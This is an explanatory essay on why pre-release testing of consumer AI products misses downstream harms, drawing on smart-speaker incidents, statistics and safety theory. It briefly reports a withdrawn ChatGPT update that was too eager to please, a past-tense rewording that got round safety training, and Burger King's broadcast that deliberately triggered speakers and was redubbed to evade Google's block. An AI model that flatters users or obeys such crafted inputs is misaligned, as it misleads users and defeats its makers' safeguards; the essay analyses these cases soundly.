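# Why the downstream consequences of consumer AI products are hard to predict before release

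## What a downstream consequence is, and what testing before release can show

Consumer AI products are devices and services for the general public whose behaviour depends on a machine-learning model, which is software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Examples include smart speakers, chatbots such as ChatGPT, talking toys, and many connected thermostats and cameras. Makers test these products before release, often at length. Some still cause harm, often several steps removed from any error by the product itself. How much of this harm a maker could have foreseen, and how, is a newer form of a question that sociologists and safety engineers have debated for decades.

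A downstream consequence is an effect that a product has after its immediate output, through the people, other devices or other systems that respond to that output. The events leading to it form a causal chain, in which each event makes the next possible and the last is the harm.

Suppose a family buys a robot vacuum cleaner that learns when their flat is empty and cleans then. The flat already has a thermostat that uses a motion sensor to learn when people are at home. The vacuum triggers the sensor at ten every weekday, and after a week or two the thermostat begins to treat the flat as occupied on weekday mornings. It heats the empty flat through January. One Friday night the credit on the family's prepaid gas meter runs out, and everyone wakes up cold. The cold bedroom is a downstream consequence of the vacuum, as distinct from its immediate output, a clean floor.

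Each device in that flat did what the family had bought it to do: the sensor detected movement, the thermostat responded to the sensor, and the vacuum kept out of people's way. Engineers can call this an interaction failure, meaning one caused by a combination of parts that each work as designed. Real chains of events often combine such interactions with small errors, as when an Amazon Echo speaker sent a private conversation to one of its owner's contacts in 2018.

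### The usual checks

Pre-release testing covers every check a company runs before a product or update reaches the general public. Companies rarely describe these checks in detail. One of the fuller accounts is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too eager to please.

Engineers usually start by testing individual components, such as a speech recogniser or a motion sensor, against their specifications. OpenAI does something similar when training models. Its staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate that. Component tests are good at locating a faulty part but reveal very little about how parts behave in combination. Twenty parts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. In a home, many of the parts come from other companies, and some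 had not yet been designed when the first product went on sale.

The next step is offline evaluation, in which testers run the model on a fixed set of inputs and score the outputs, with no live users. It is cheap, and the fixed inputs let testers compare one version with the next. OpenAI uses such tests for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. It also runs safety evaluations that can block a launch, though in 2025 these dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Testers cannot observe offline how people respond to the outputs, such as whether someone believes a wrong answer, acts on it and comes back the next day with a worse question.

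Red teaming means having people or programs try to make the product fail. It can turn up failures that no fixed list contains, sometimes with very simple tricks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. But a red team's success shows only that a failure is possible, not how often ordinary customers will encounter it. Red teamers also tend to look for attacks, so they may miss cases like that of the family with the vacuum cleaner, where there was no attack. Not every release is red teamed, either. OpenAI describes red teaming as a step for its most advanced models and for products that open up risky new kinds of use.

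Next, people try the product, usually starting with staff. At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend time talking to each new model, a step the company calls "vibe checks". Volunteers may follow, and after the withdrawn update OpenAI said it would in some cases add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback. These trials are the first check in which a chain of causes can include a person's behaviour. A volunteer with both a robot vacuum and a learning thermostat might well have noticed the warm, empty flat, provided the trial ran in winter and lasted longer than a week. But volunteers are few, and unlike ordinary customers they have chosen to take part in a trial. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points to research showing that people take up technology differently in everyday life than in controlled experiments, and quotes a study of a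 hospital where deaths rose after it introduced a computerised ordering system meant to reduce medical error.

The checks described so far can give conflicting results for the same product. In a pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested AI applications with offline prompts, red teaming and what it calls field testing, where people use the application for realistic tasks. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk.

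| Application | Offline prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must not reveal plots | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so the table supports comparisons only within each row. The TV guide looked safer in offline testing than in actual use, and the meal planner looked worse. Part of the gap arises because only the field score can include users' own opinions. With the expert annotators' labels alone, the TV guide's score still rises from 2.29 offline to 3.58 in the field, and the meal planner's still falls from 6.30 to 3.56. The scripts may explain some of the gap. The meal planner's offline test consisted of eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one for a person with coeliac disease and one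 for the food "the more raw, the better". Most people planning dinner make easier requests. This pilot used only a handful of prompts, so the exact scores are not reliable. But offline testing understated the risk of one product and overstated that of the other, so a maker could not correct the error by adding a margin.

In an A/B test, the maker gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. The users are real customers with real purposes, and because they are assigned at random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the update. The weakness is in what the maker records. OpenAI looks at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If an update seriously harms one user in 10,000 and 50,000 people receive it in the test, about five will be harmed.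 That is far too few to shift an average, and some of the five may have clicked thumbs up. These data also don't record harm to anyone other than the user.

The last kind of test is a staged rollout, in which the maker releases the product to growing shares of users and can stop or reverse the release. Enough people use the product for rare events to occur, but those events affect customers, so a staged rollout limits the damage from a failure more than it predicts one. It also works only for harms that someone at the company learns about before the next stage begins. Most rollouts end too soon to catch a harm that builds over six weeks, such as a rising gas bill.

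### How much a clean test proves

Each of these checks can end with a long run of trials and no failure. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much we can conclude from that result.

Let p be the unknown probability that the product fails in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent of one another. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

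(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. In the published series that Eypasch collected, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. By this rule, the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest. The approximation is close even for small numbers. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

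People use consumer products so often that even a rare failure can happen many times a day. Ten thousand trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which at a million uses a day means 300 failures a day. That is the worst case compatible with the data, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. Smaller tests can miss fairly common faults. A fault that occurs once in 30,000 uses has about a 72% chance of not appearing in 10,000 trials, but it would occur about 33 times a day after release. If it doesn't appear, testers can't distinguish the product from a perfect one unless they can forecast failures too rare to show up in the test.

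Even 300 trials may be too few, because the rule assumes that trials are independent. If 50 volunteers each use a speaker 200 times, the maker has 10,000 trials. But if the fault depends on something about the household, such as an accent or a particular television, the maker has really tested only 50 households, and the bound is 3/50, so up to 6% of homes could have the problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety practice, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups by age or gender. If only 200 of the 10,000 speaker trials involved children, the bound for children is 3/200, or 1.5%.

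The larger assumption is that test inputs resemble real use. Suppose the 10,000 trials perfectly represent 99% of what customers do, and the remaining 1% is situations nobody included, such as a vacuum cleaner crossing a room with a motion sensor. The trials give no upper bound on the failure rate in that 1%. If the product fails there one time in ten, a million daily uses produce 1,000 failures from the untested part alone, or 10,000 if it fails there every time. Running another 90,000 trials of the same kind would not change either number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and behaviour in the world an "evaluation gap", and attributes it partly to the variety of uses, which makes it very hard to design tests for every way of failing.

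A clean trial result also covers only the failures that someone chose to score. The thermostat could pass any number of trials for detecting movement without anyone recording who or what had moved.

### Merton, Collingridge and Perrow

In a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave several reasons why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody expected. One is ignorance, which is sometimes rational because finding things out takes time and money that people need for other purposes. Another is error, especially assuming that what worked before will work again. The thermostat's designers made this error when they assumed that movement in a living room meant a person or a pet, as it had for years. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they do not look past it, or hold values that keep them from considering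 the alternatives. Finally, a public prediction can change what people do and so fail to come true. Merton noted that an unforeseen effect need not be bad. Andrews adds that people can foresee an effect without intending it. For example, a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness does not intend the drowsiness, but knows about it and tells the patient not to drive.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that a society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify the change, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The standard example was the motor car, which was still easy to redesign in 1908, when no one could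 have predicted its effect on the air. Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with this advice. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which requires the prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's view that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late seems right for consumer AI. Software is also far easier to recall than a car, and OpenAI needed only about a day to return ChatGPT to its previous version, but no company can recall a recording that has already reached somebody else's phone.

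Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, traces the difficulty to two properties of a system's structure. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow, so a change in one directly affects the other. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine and spread faster than anyone can work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. A connected home has a lot of interactive complexity, but only some of its parts are tightly coupled. A spoken command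 can unlock a door within a second or so, while the gas bill takes weeks to grow, which leaves time for somebody to notice.

The main objection to Perrow came from researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. They had watched aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and fire crews, which were all hazardous and apparently both complex and tightly coupled, and had found very few accidents. They credited the way these organisations were run, with leaders who put safety first, staff who shared a culture of reliability, close study of near misses, and plenty of backup. If they were right, accidents in such systems are avoidable and Perrow was too gloomy. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the examples do not fit. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately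 uncoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft so far apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers had themselves written that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. The maker of a thermostat has no such knowledge of the homes where it will be installed, so the safety record of these organisations gives the maker only limited reassurance.

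Dulac and colleagues nevertheless agree that Perrow was too pessimistic, for a different reason. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and showed that backup parts add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. But designers can also simplify a system, loosen its couplings, or add interlocks that prevent an action until some condition holds. They can do this without listing every possible accident. A thermostat that waited for a second sign that someone was home, such as a phone joining the home network, would not have heated the flat for a vacuum cleaner, even if its designers had never thought of vacuum cleaners.

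## The Echo speaker that sent a private conversation to a contact

In 2018, Amazon's Echo speaker read out the recipient's name and waited for the user to confirm before it sent a voice message. In May of that year, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, nevertheless sent a couple's private conversation to one of their contacts.

The Seattle television station KIRO 7 broke the story. The woman, who gave only her first name, Danielle, had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security. One of her husband's employees phoned from Seattle, 176 miles away, and told the couple to unplug them all because someone was hacking them. Her husband didn't believe it until the employee mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors. Danielle said that an Amazon engineer later confirmed her story from the device's logs and apologised about 15 times in half an hour.

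Amazon's statement to the station described four errors in a row:

1. A word in the couple's conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the speaker woke up.
2. The software interpreted what they said next as a request to send a message. The speaker asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. The software matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list. The speaker read out the name, followed by "right?"
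4. The software interpreted yet more conversation as the answer "right", and the message went out.

Amazon called this extremely rare, but it may not have been the first such incident. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* reports that a man in North Carolina had said the year before that his Echo sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent.

Danielle disputed one part of Amazon's account, saying the device never audibly warned her that it was about to send anything. Paez, in *Alexa Recording Conversations*, also found this part of Amazon's account hard to believe, since people usually react when a speaker interrupts them, and with a device in every room, somebody would probably be within earshot. Both accounts could still be true, because a log can show that a speaker played a question but not whether anyone heard it. An Echo has seven microphones and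 noise-cancelling technology, so with its volume turned down it might pick up a conversation from too far away for anyone to hear its replies.

### How a speaker recognises its wake word

Smart speakers listen all the time, but most send audio to the maker's computers only after detecting the wake word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues give the fullest public account of how this works in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), for which they reverse-engineered a first-generation Echo. The speaker runs a small speech-recognition model, less than 2 MB for the wake word "Computer", which gives each candidate sound a score between 0 and 1. The speaker wakes if the score is above 0.57. If the score is between 0.1 and 0.57, it registers a near miss and uploads nothing. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or is in a call, presumably because its own sound makes the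 user harder to hear. A word that scores 0.5 would therefore wake the speaker during a song but not in a quiet room.

Raising the wake-word detection threshold reduces accidental triggers, the sounds that an assistant mistakes for its wake word, but it also makes the speaker miss more people who are talking to it, and no threshold eliminates both errors.

Amazon added a second check for the wake word in May 2017, a year before the Portland incident. Once the speaker wakes, it streams audio to Amazon's computers, starting about half a second before the wake word, and a larger model there checks for the word again. The stream stops within a second or two if the larger model doesn't detect the word; otherwise the speaker may upload ten seconds or more. The false wake in Portland presumably passed both checks.

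To find out how often this happens, Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 24-hour samples of television shows, news broadcasts and recorded speech, and taped light sensors to the smart speakers to detect when their indicators lit up. They played each sample twice and replayed each suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a similar word such as "Alexander".

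The table gives the results for the English wake words. The third column covers recordings of real dinner parties, which made up one of the 13 days of audio. Some of the example phrases come from Schönherr and colleagues' project page.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers, all 13 days | Dinner parties only, 1 day | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 198 | 1 | "Montana" |
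| Alexa (Amazon) | 100 | 1 | "unacceptable" |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 3 | "commuter" |
| Amazon (Amazon) | 67 | 10 | "and the zone" |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 0 | "tobacco" |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 7 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 9 | 1 | "a city" |

"Alexa" had about one accidental trigger for every three hours of audio, and "Hey Siri" had one for every 35 hours. The ranking was different at the dinner parties, where "Alexa" triggered by accident much less often than "Amazon" or "OK Google", perhaps because friends at dinner say "OK, cool" more often than newsreaders do. The counts for a single day are small, and the guests spoke less than people on television. Even so, a maker that tested only with television could easily choose the wrong wake word for dinner parties.

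A separate team working at the same time got broadly similar results. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played two rounds of 134 hours of television and in some cases observed 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, a tenth of false activations lasted at least ten seconds.

These counts describe the hardware and software of around 2020, and makers update both. Later measurements aren't directly comparable. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) reports tests of words evolved by a search program to resemble each wake word. The best of them woke the Alexa, Google and Siri devices every time and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time, but some sounded so close to the wake word that a person might have confused them too. In September 2026, researchers at Samsung still described false wake-ups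 as "a persistent challenge".

### Predicting false wakes from a dictionary

Schönherr and colleagues also tried to predict accidental triggers without playing any television. They took a pronouncing dictionary, which lists words as sequences of speech sounds, and measured how far each word was from the wake word:

distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of sounds that have to be substituted, deleted and inserted to turn one word into the other. N is the total number of sounds, and s, d and i are the weights for each kind of change. In the best version, the weight also depended on the sounds involved, so that replacing a vowel with a similar vowel counted less than replacing it with a consonant.

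The team then had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers. For "Alexa", they ended up with 52 words that woke the speaker, plausibly because they sounded like the wake word. They tuned the formula on the other wake words and used it to rank all 50,000 words by their distance from "Alexa". The closest 100 included 24 of the 52, while a random 100 would usually have included none.

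The method worked less well for "Cortana", and it found none of the very few triggers for Google's wake words. It also can't predict a trigger like the car horn in *The Simpsons* that woke an Alexa speaker. But a maker could have used it to list likely accidental triggers before selling any speakers. The team reported more than 1,000 verified triggers across its experiments. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), puts the published collection at more than 350.

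The makers had clearly predicted false wakes, since they had built a second check. The events that followed the false wake in Portland were harder to foresee.

### The chance of four errors in a row

Amazon called the string of events unlikely, and a simple calculation seems to agree. Suppose that each of the four errors happens one time in 100 and that they are independent, so that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of all four is then

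0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. Suppose also that there are a billion opportunities a day for the chain to start. That is about 25 a day for each of the 40 million Americans who, according to a forecast quoted by Hessler (2018), in *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation*, would use an Amazon speaker at least monthly that year. The result is still 10 misdirected messages a day. All these figures are illustrative, not measurements.

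The assumption of independence matters far more than the number of opportunities. The general rule for a chain is

P(all four) = P(wake) × P(request | wake) × P(name | wake and request) × P(confirmation | wake, request and name),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each later factor is the chance of an error once the earlier errors have already happened. Keep the false wake at 1 in 100, but let each later error have a chance of 1 in 10 once the chain has reached it:

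0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

That is 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 cases a day. The total is a thousand times higher than before, although the first error is no more common. The true number in 2018 was almost certainly much lower, since 10,000 cases a day would have drawn more news coverage. But multiplying four error rates that were measured separately, on ordinary speech, can give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

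There are good reasons to expect dependence here, and Schönherr and colleagues measured one instance of it. About half of the sounds that falsely triggered the speaker's small model also triggered the larger model in the cloud, though the share varied by wake word. The larger model would rarely mistake an ordinary word for "Alexa", but it receives only words that already sound like "Alexa". Microsoft's second check did much better, catching all but 8 of 197 false wakes, although that may be partly because its speaker woke so easily that many of the sounds were poor matches.

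After a false wake, the software also treats what it hears as speech addressed to it. The couple kept talking, so every later step used the same voices, in the same room, with the same background noise. Before the wake, the software had to detect one unusual word in hours of chatter. Now it had to detect a command, then a name from a list, then a yes or a no, and the yes could be a word as common in conversation as "right".

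Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) describe in the Samsung paper, *Not All Speech Is Intent*, how hard it is to recover at this stage. Speech recognisers sometimes turn background talk into the nearest valid phrase, so the transcript can be a sensible command with no sign that the user didn't mean to give one. The researchers tested a language model that used the audio, transcript and context to judge whether an activation was intended. At one of its stricter settings, it caught only 25% of the false wakes. With a memory of mistakes inferred from users' earlier reactions, such as saying "stop", it caught 41%, though the test included some of the recordings used to build that memory.

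This stage matters more if assistants let people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (Sowański, Leszczyński et al., 2026) tested a general-purpose voice model, gpt-realtime-mini, on several hours of artificial household conversation. The model responded to all 158 remarks that contained the wake word and to 140 of 141 follow-up remarks meant for it. But it stayed silent for only 18.6% of the remarks that people addressed to one another, producing 517 false responses an hour. The conversations were synthetic and the model had no special training for the task, so a product would not necessarily perform this badly. Smaller models trained for the task in the same study did far better overall, but missed at least a fifth of the follow-ups.

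### Why the spoken confirmation failed

A confirmation is useful if it is likely to fail at different times from the step it checks. The Echo used the same microphones and speech recogniser for the request and the confirmation, and both relied on the assumption that someone was talking to the device. If that assumption was false, both were likely to be wrong.

The second spoken question also added little protection, because the same low volume or closed door could keep a user from hearing both. If the couple were too far away to hear "To whom?", they were probably too far away to hear the name read out a few seconds later. The questions were useful when a user had asked to send a message and the software had picked the wrong name, which is probably the case the designers had in mind.

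The designers could have made the confirmation more independent by requiring a tap on a phone, which no conversation can imitate, or by having the user repeat the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues suggest similar repetition for ending a proposed privacy mode, in which the speaker would ignore everything until someone said "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa". In the illustrative calculation, lowering the last factor from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would cut the daily total from 10,000 to 1,000. Either change would annoy people who use a speaker because their hands are full, so a maker has to decide whether messages are risky enough to justify the inconvenience. Amazon offered to switch off messaging on Danielle's account and leave the smart-home features working, but she wanted a refund.

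Ordinary tests of a wake-word detector would probably not have shown Amazon this chain of events before release. *Streaming Transformer for Hardware Efficient Voice Trigger Detection and False Trigger Mitigation* (2021) describes tests on 2,000 hours of speech without the wake phrase, plus recordings from 80 households that used a speaker daily for two weeks. That is plenty of data for counting false wakes, but a test of the detector alone ends at the false wake, which was only the first step in the Portland case. Even if the testers had also watched for misdirected messages and seen none, they could only have concluded, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 4% of households had one in a two-week period.

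A better test would start with a false wake. With the dependent figures above, testers who began with ordinary speech would need about 300,000 opportunities for a 95% chance of seeing one complete chain. If they began with a false wake and let a recorded conversation run on, they would need about 3,000. A team could do this by pairing each of 1,000 known triggers with three different stretches of household talk. The test would show that the chain was possible and roughly how often a false wake led to a message. The team would still need to think of running it. Hazard analysis, a structured procedure for listing how a system could cause harm, is one way to prompt the idea.

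### From accidental recordings to the courts

Most accidental recordings never reached anybody's contacts, but strangers heard some of them because the makers had people transcribe and label recordings to improve the software. In 2019, journalists reported that these reviewers were listening to customers, and many companies paused their review programmes after the uproar. Bonifield (2026), in *Google will settle its Assistant spying lawsuit for $68 million*, traces the Google case to a report by the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS, whose sources recalled hearing private conversations that Google's assistant had recorded by mistake.

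This chain needed only one technical error, the false wake. The speaker then uploaded the audio, the company stored it, and a reviewer listened to it, all as the company intended. Because the chain didn't depend on a rare combination of events, a maker could have predicted it without a long trial by tracing where an accidental recording would go. The maker could also have estimated how many private conversations its reviewers would hear by multiplying the number of false wakes by the share of recordings it chose to send for review.

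Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a customer lawsuit alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations through unintended activations and that Apple had shared them with contractors. The settlement covered devices owned between September 2014 and the end of 2024, and Apple admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. Claimants had expected up to $20 a device but received $8.02 in January 2026, after about $35 million in fees and costs, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) counts 2.19 million claims, out of an estimated 85.2 million eligible people, while iDrop News gives 2.4 million claims.

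The Google case began in July 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that Google collected recordings from what they called "false accepts" and used them, partly to improve its speech recognition. They also objected to advertising based on those recordings (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Google denied wrongdoing. A federal judge gave final approval to the $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026 (Rijo, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, 2026). About 1.49 million people filed claims, and the lawyers will receive about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs. Payments could not begin until the court entered a judgment.

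Because both companies settled, neither case established how many private conversations the assistants had recorded. The Google settlement also pays people more for buying a device than for being recorded by one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* gives buyers four points for each Google device, up to three devices. Someone whose conversation Google's assistant recorded by mistake gets one point, however many times it happened. Rijo expects that point to be worth between $2 and $10.

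## Speakers that acted on television and the web

The Portland speaker acted only on what people in the room said. But smart speakers also pick up sound from the television, and they read out answers from websites that their makers don't control. In three well-known incidents, two in 2017 and one in 2021, the outcome depended on words from outside the home.

### The San Diego dollhouses

Quartz reported that on the morning of 5 January 2017, the San Diego television station CW6 ran an item about a six-year-old in Texas who had ordered a $170 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies through an Amazon Echo Dot. The presenter, Jim Patton, said, "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" According to the trade magazine Adweek, the station then reported that viewers "all over San Diego" were complaining that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses.

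Some news outlets reported these attempts as purchases, but nobody seems to have found a completed one. Patton said that "a handful" of people had reported attempts and that he didn't think any had gone through (Hackett, 2017, *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*). A source told Adweek that there had been no influx of orders. A month later, the fact-checking site Snopes still could not find a viewer who had received a dollhouse. Its staff tried variations of the girl's request on two devices, and Alexa never ordered anything without giving a price and waiting for a "yes". The broadcast certainly happened and probably woke some speakers, but the evidence that it woke them is what viewers told the station.

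Amazon doubted even the original order. The company told Adweek that the girl would have had to make four mistakes, by requesting and confirming the dollhouse and then requesting and confirming the cookies. But as in Portland, the steps aren't independent, because a six-year-old who has just asked for a dollhouse is quite likely to say yes when a speaker offers her one. However, Snopes describes a log in which Alexa answered her request with "Sorry, I couldn't find the answer to your question". The BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment* reports that the parcels arrived the next morning, so perhaps the order came from another exchange.

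If speakers did wake across San Diego, the spoken confirmation probably stopped the purchases. The programme had moved on by the time a speaker could ask for a "yes", and anyone in the room had good reason to say no. In Portland, by contrast, the speaker picked up both the request and the confirming word "right" from the same conversation. A broadcaster who wanted sales could have scripted a pause and then a "yes". A four-digit purchase code would have blocked those purchases, since no broadcaster knows every customer's code, but Amazon made the code optional and switched voice purchasing on by default.

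### The Whopper advertisement

Three months after Patton set off speakers by accident, Burger King did so deliberately. On 12 April 2017 it released a 15-second advertisement in which an actor in the restaurant's uniform said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers near a television then read out the first line of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. A person familiar with the matter told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Burger King had not consulted Google.

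Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the advertisement let strangers decide what the speakers would read out. A user called "Fermachado123" gave the article a glowing first sentence. The username resembles the name of Fernando Machado, a senior marketing executive at Burger King, and the company would neither confirm nor deny that he had made the edit. Other people added that the burger was "cancer-causing" and contained cyanide. IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* reports that edits also mentioned toenails and a "medium-sized child". Such changes could reach a speaker within minutes. Wikipedia's editors eventually restored a plain description and locked the page.

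Google blocked the advertisement after about three hours. Speakers still lit up when the ad played but stayed silent, although they would answer a person who asked about the burger. Google did not explain how the block worked, but NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug* reports The Verge's guess that Google had registered the sound clip, as it did with its own commercials.

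That night Burger King aired new versions during two late-night talk shows. Adland's *Burger King redubs "Connected Whopper" ad, triggers Google devices again* reports at least three new voices, including a woman's and a very high-pitched one. The company said that these versions "100% triggered" the speakers and that talk about it on Twitter had risen by 300% in a day, so it had no incentive to stop. Most test plans assume that outside content isn't aimed at the product, but here the advertiser was working around the fix.

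### One broadcast, many homes

Failures are correlated when one cause makes many devices fail together. Suppose each of a million speakers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an unwanted command on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 speakers fail every day. Now suppose all the failures come from television. On one day in 1,000, a broadcast sets off every speaker, and on the other days nothing happens. The average is still 1,000 a day, and each owner's risk is the same.

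A trial would look completely different, though. If 100 households try the speaker for 30 days, the maker has 3,000 speaker-days. With independent failures, the chance of seeing none is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

With failures from a shared broadcast, it is

0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

Recruiting 10,000 households wouldn't improve the second figure, because they would all be watching the same 30 days of television.

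Real homes are somewhere in between, since people watch different channels and keep their speakers in different rooms. Statisticians measure the dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent homes and 1 for homes that always fail together. For estimating an average failure rate, n homes are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 homes and a correlation of just 0.01, that comes to about 99. As a rough guide, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% after a clean trial, where a tester who assumed independence would report 0.03%.

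Makers had plenty of warning about this type of failure. The BBC recalls that a 2014 advertisement in which the actor Aaron Paul said "Xbox On" woke many viewers' consoles. Fortune (2018) traces Amazon's own concern to a September 2014 patent, from before the Echo's introduction, that dealt with broadcasts that might wake many devices at once and overload the company's servers. Testers could not have known what Patton would say, but they could have played any recording of "Alexa, order me a dollhouse" through a television and watched what the speaker did.

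### Acoustic fingerprinting

Amazon's main remedy is acoustic fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from a compact summary of its sound. VentureBeat describes the method from a post Amazon published before the 2019 Super Bowl. The software divides the sound into short overlapping time windows and overlapping frequency bands, then measures the energy in each to produce a grid of numbers. It reduces each two-by-two block of the grid to a single bit.

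Suppose two neighbouring bands have energies of 5 and 3 in one window, then 6 and 1 in the next. The gap between them has grown from 2 to 5, so the bit is 1; it would be 0 if the gap had shrunk. The energies are on a logarithmic scale, so turning down the television lowers all four numbers by the same amount and leaves the bit unchanged. Two recordings match if few enough of their bits differ.

The speaker itself checks audio against some fingerprints. Schönherr and colleagues found a local database of 50 entries on a first-generation Echo, and Amazon added about 40 fingerprints to it each week, mostly for its own advertisements then on air. The speaker's processor limits the size of this database. Amazon's computers check the audio against a larger collection and can also compare the words that follow "Alexa".

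Amazon also looks for simultaneous triggers, because neither collection helps with a remark nobody expected. The system compares each incoming request with a sample of others arriving at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, the system treats it as a possible broadcast and can tell the speakers to stop. It keeps the fingerprint to catch repeats. In January 2019 the comedian Stephen Colbert told Alexa on air to buy 20 bundles of paper towels. *An 'acoustic fingerprint' should keep Alexa from waking during Amazon's Super Bowl ad*, in Popular Science, reports that when its reporter replayed the joke, an Echo Dot woke briefly and switched itself off.

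This turns the correlation into an advantage, because a broadcast is easier to detect when it wakes more speakers. But Amazon says it keeps at most 80 to 90% of speakers from responding. Even then, a broadcast that would otherwise set off a million speakers would still set off 100,000 to 200,000. The live check also can't find a match until some speakers have woken and uploaded audio, and it works less well when people stream a programme at different times.

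A stored fingerprint covers only one recording. If Google did register the sound of the Whopper advertisement, the new voice in Burger King's redubbed versions would have changed the pattern of bits, which would explain why they were not blocked. A live check should work better on redubbed versions, since every home receives the same new voice at the same time.

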